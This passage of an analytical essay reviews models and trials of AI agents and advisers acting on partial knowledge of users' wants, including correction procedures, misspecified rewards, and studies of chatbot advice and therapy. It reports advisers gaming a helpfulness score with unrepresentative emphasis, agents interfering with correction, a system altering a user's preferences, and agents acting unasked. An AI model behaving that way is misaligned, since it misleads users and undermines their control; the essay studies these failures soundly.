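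With an efficient agent, small steps are sure to help if the person lists whatever would raise her score most per unit of resources at that moment. At the start, a little more interviewing is worth 16 times as much to the applicant as the goodwill it uses. After two rounds they are worth the same, so she switches the agent off with a score of −8, the best the limit allows. If the agent completes five rounds before she checks, her score is −32.5. The guarantee therefore holds only if the agent changes little between her checks and doesn't interfere with her corrections.

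Where it holds, it guarantees her more than Turner's non-obstruction, which ensures only that she can do at least as well with the agent as without it.

Correction can stall when there are more attributes. Suppose the applicant also cares about free time, scored in the same way. Her levels are 8 for free time, 2 for interviews and 2 for goodwill, and the limit on their total is 12. Her score is about −8.1. If she can list only one attribute and picks interviews, the agent may take the resources from goodwill, which she needs just as much, rather than from free time, which she has plenty of.

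Combining the two remedies avoids this problem. She names the attribute she needs most and the one she can best spare, and the agent trades the second for the first while keeping everything else fixed. Trading free time for interviews gives her 5 of each and a score of −5. Trading free time for goodwill next raises her score to about −3.3, and further rounds bring it closer to −3, the best possible score, with 4 of every attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always converges on the best outcome, but it requires the difficult assumptions of both remedies.

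One reviewer objects that the person has to know what she cares about most, and that if she knew her preferences well enough to work that out, she could have given them to the agent. This seems too strong, because the applicant can tell that she would rather have another interview than another favour she could still ask for, even if she can't score every life she might lead. She does have to notice what is happening, however, and that may be hard because former colleagues who are tired of her messages seldom tell her.

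The model also keeps her preferences fixed. If the agent could change them, as the system changed Bob's, she would no longer want the same things when she corrected it at the tenth check as when she switched it on.

An instruction can also fail by including something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a formula containing the right goal can still go badly wrong if it gives even slight credit to a means. Suppose a trip is worth 100 points to a man, and each trip takes about 50 weeks of saving. To encourage saving, someone adds 5 points for every week he has the money ready. An agent then collects 5 points a week if it never books the trip and about 2 a week if it does, so the man keeps his money and never travels.

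### Advice that discourages people from looking further

An agent's partial knowledge should be less dangerous when it only gives advice, because the user knows her own wants and takes the last step herself. But the advice may still not help her. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, construct a case in which a rational user gains nothing from an adviser that gives only accurate information. The adviser's score depends on how helpful it seems during the conversation, so it can do well by stressing whatever is unexpectedly good or bad about a product, even if that is unrepresentative. They suggest judging satisfaction after the user has acted, as Liang and colleagues did with their shoppers.

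Even an adviser with no such incentive can make decisions worse. In *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026), a rational person receives advice, chooses how much time or effort to put into finding out more, and then acts. Chen and colleagues distinguish the quality of the final decision from its net value, which is that quality minus the time or effort used.

Let $G(\mu)$ be the expected quality of her decision if she starts from the beliefs $\mu$ and looks further for as long as it is worth her while. Without advice, her beliefs are $\mu_0$. Each possible piece of advice $y$ arrives with probability $\alpha_y$ and moves them to $\mu_y$. The advice lowers the average quality of her decision when

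$$\sum_y \alpha_y\, G(\mu_y) < G(\mu_0).$$

Some advice will lower the quality of decisions, from some starting beliefs, exactly when $G$ is not convex. A function is convex if its average over any set of points is at least its value at the average of those points. If there are only two possibilities, such as ill and well, $G$ is always convex and advice can't lower the quality of decisions, but it can if there are three.

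In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of a mild illness, a 10% chance of a severe one, and a 60% chance of a condition in which treatment does harm. Treatment scores +1 for the mild illness, +3 for the severe one, and −3 for the third condition. Not treating scores 0. Without AI, the doctor finds it worth running some tests, which catch some cases of each illness. Then she gets an AI system that identifies severe illness with certainty, so she treats every severe case. For the other patients, treatment is twice as likely to harm as to help, and further tests are no longer worth running. She therefore treats none of them, including those with the mild illness.

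| | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of finding out more | 0.244 | 0 |
| Net value | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The decision is 17.6% worse on average, although the advice was never wrong. If a person is deciding for herself, the effort she saves on testing outweighs the loss in quality, so by her own lights the advice helped. But if the doctor saves the effort and the patient lives with the decision, the patient is worse off on average. Chen and colleagues also give an example, with a different measure of the effort of getting information, in which advice lowers even the net value, meaning the value of the decision minus that effort.

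Improving the advice a little may not help. Whenever some advice does this kind of damage, there is a way of making advice steadily more informative that first makes decisions worse and then makes them better. Decisions get worse at first because people stop looking for themselves before the advice is good enough to replace what they would have found.

These proofs show that harm is possible, but not how common it is. In another of the paper's examples, where advice shifts attention towards routine cases, quality falls by only about 0.6%. Chen and colleagues also assume that people know exactly how reliable the advice is. Someone who trusts it too much will stop looking sooner than the doctor in their example, while a suspicious person may check everything regardless. A developer who recorded only the time saved would count the doctor's case as a success. Chen and colleagues suggest recording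 whether people still run tests, search and verify after getting advice.

### Trials of advice about people's own lives

Only trials with real people can show how often any of this happens. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports one of the larger ones, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The trial recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, for a 20-minute conversation with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about their hobbies. About 95% answered further questions two to three weeks later.

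Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. That figure is less striking given that 59.5% of the hobby group said the same. But even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice.

It did not leave them feeling better than the hobby group. On a wellbeing score that combined ten questionnaires, they scored 0.09 lower than that group right after the conversation and 0.02 lower at follow-up, a difference that chance could easily explain. The plausible range for the follow-up difference runs from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher, so any average benefit over a chat about hobbies was probably tiny. When Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice people followed had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers. Depression or anxiety scores rose into the clinical range for roughly 6 to 8% of people in every group.

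People who followed advice improved more than people who ignored it, but this was also true in the hobby group. A developer could easily quote the first result and leave out the second. Someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The trial compared one conversation with a chatbot against another, so it can't show whether either was better than no conversation. Wellbeing is also an imprecise measure of how good advice is. A person who takes a chatbot's advice to leave a bad job may be right to leave and glad of it, but no happier three weeks later. The participants had more protection than ordinary users, because a second program checked every answer and replaced harmful ones. Without it, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful answer.

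The trial offers evidence on whether an adviser does more good when it knows more about someone. Half of the advice group talked to a model with access to their personal details and survey answers. They followed its advice slightly more often than the other half (77.7% against 73.6%), and their wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher, level with the hobby group's.

In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from a survey. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The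 final survey came straight after the fifth conversation, and its questions about regret covered what people had told the chatbot, not what they had done on its advice. After a pilot in which the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, Akbulut and colleagues changed its instructions, so the trial tested a calmer adviser than it otherwise would have.

### Trials of companionship and therapy

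Researchers from OpenAI and MIT studied heavier use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, and measured outcomes such as loneliness and contact with other people. In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the amount of use was not randomised, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. This trial also had no comparison group that went without the chatbot.

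Some trials compare a chatbot with something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion, or to play word games. After three weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships. Four weeks after the study ended, the researchers also checked who was still using the chatbot or the games. That measures whether people want more of something, but Kirk and colleagues found that people can want something more while liking it less. The news site 404 Media reports a study of new college students in which texting with a random person had a significant effect on loneliness and talking to a chatbot did not.

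*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people spent four days thinking about their careers, in conversation with a GPT-4o agent or by writing in an online journal. The researchers ran it first with students and then with a national online sample. Those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. This would be a loss if the agent talked them out of plans that suited them, but a benefit if it helped them see that a plan was a poor one. The researchers surveyed participants again a month later, which is a short time for judging a career.

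The clearest benefits come from systems built to treat a particular problem. In "Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment" (2025), Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues gave about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to Therabot, a chatbot trained for therapy. The rest went on a waiting list. After eight weeks, depressed participants' scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list. This trial does compare having a chatbot with having none, though people on a waiting list know they are missing something, which may affect how they feel.

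A second example is *AI-guided digital intervention with physiological monitoring reduces intrusive memories after experimental trauma* (2025). Healthy volunteers watched distressing films, and an AI guide then led some of them through an established exercise for preventing unwanted memories. Those who did the exercise had fewer such memories over the following week, and users rated the guide 4.41 out of 5.

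Partial knowledge may matter less in cases like these. Almost everyone wants fewer intrusive memories, so the guide doesn't need to know much else about the person. It also stops when the exercise is over, long before pursuing that one goal could get in the way of the person's others. People differ more in what they want from careers and relationships, and an adviser on these continues long enough that pursuing one goal could get in the way of others.

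*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a pilot trial with Afghan women in which one group talked to GPT-4 for an hour, a second to a "supportive listener" chatbot, and a third was put on a waiting list. The researchers followed up with participants a week later. The waiting group talked to the supportive listener the day after that, so the trial could compare a chatbot with no chatbot for only one week.

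### Agents that act unasked

None of the trials described here tested an agent that acts without being asked. The participants knew they would be using an AI system, and they decided what to do with any advice it gave. About a quarter of those who discussed a problem in the British trial didn't follow the advice. An agent that acted on its own judgement would have gone ahead for them too, and the trial doesn't show how they would have felt. The trials also didn't collect the views of the partners, employers and friends affected by what participants did.

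Short trials may also miss the harm the theory predicts. The applicant's first rounds of favours help her and the later ones hurt her, so a trial that ends after one conversation, or even one month, may cover only the rounds that help. Trials can also easily miss rare harms. Opus detected regretted actions in about one in 5,500 of the Claude conversations it screened. At that rate, a trial with 2,302 conversations has roughly a two-in-three chance of containing no such case.

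A better trial, at least for users, could ask volunteers to give an agent access to their calendars and agree that it may sometimes act unprompted. For one group, the agent would make whatever changes it judged useful. For a second, it would only suggest them, and for a third, it would privately record them without changing the calendar. A month later, an outside researcher would ask all three groups how their weeks had gone and what they thought of the changes. Comparing the first group with the third would show what acting unasked adds to people's lives, and comparing it with the second would show whether asking first leaves them even better off.

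Strangers are harder to study, because a researcher who first asks people whether an agent may write to them removes the surprise. Pike was angry about an email he had no reason to expect, and people who have been asked have a reason to expect one.
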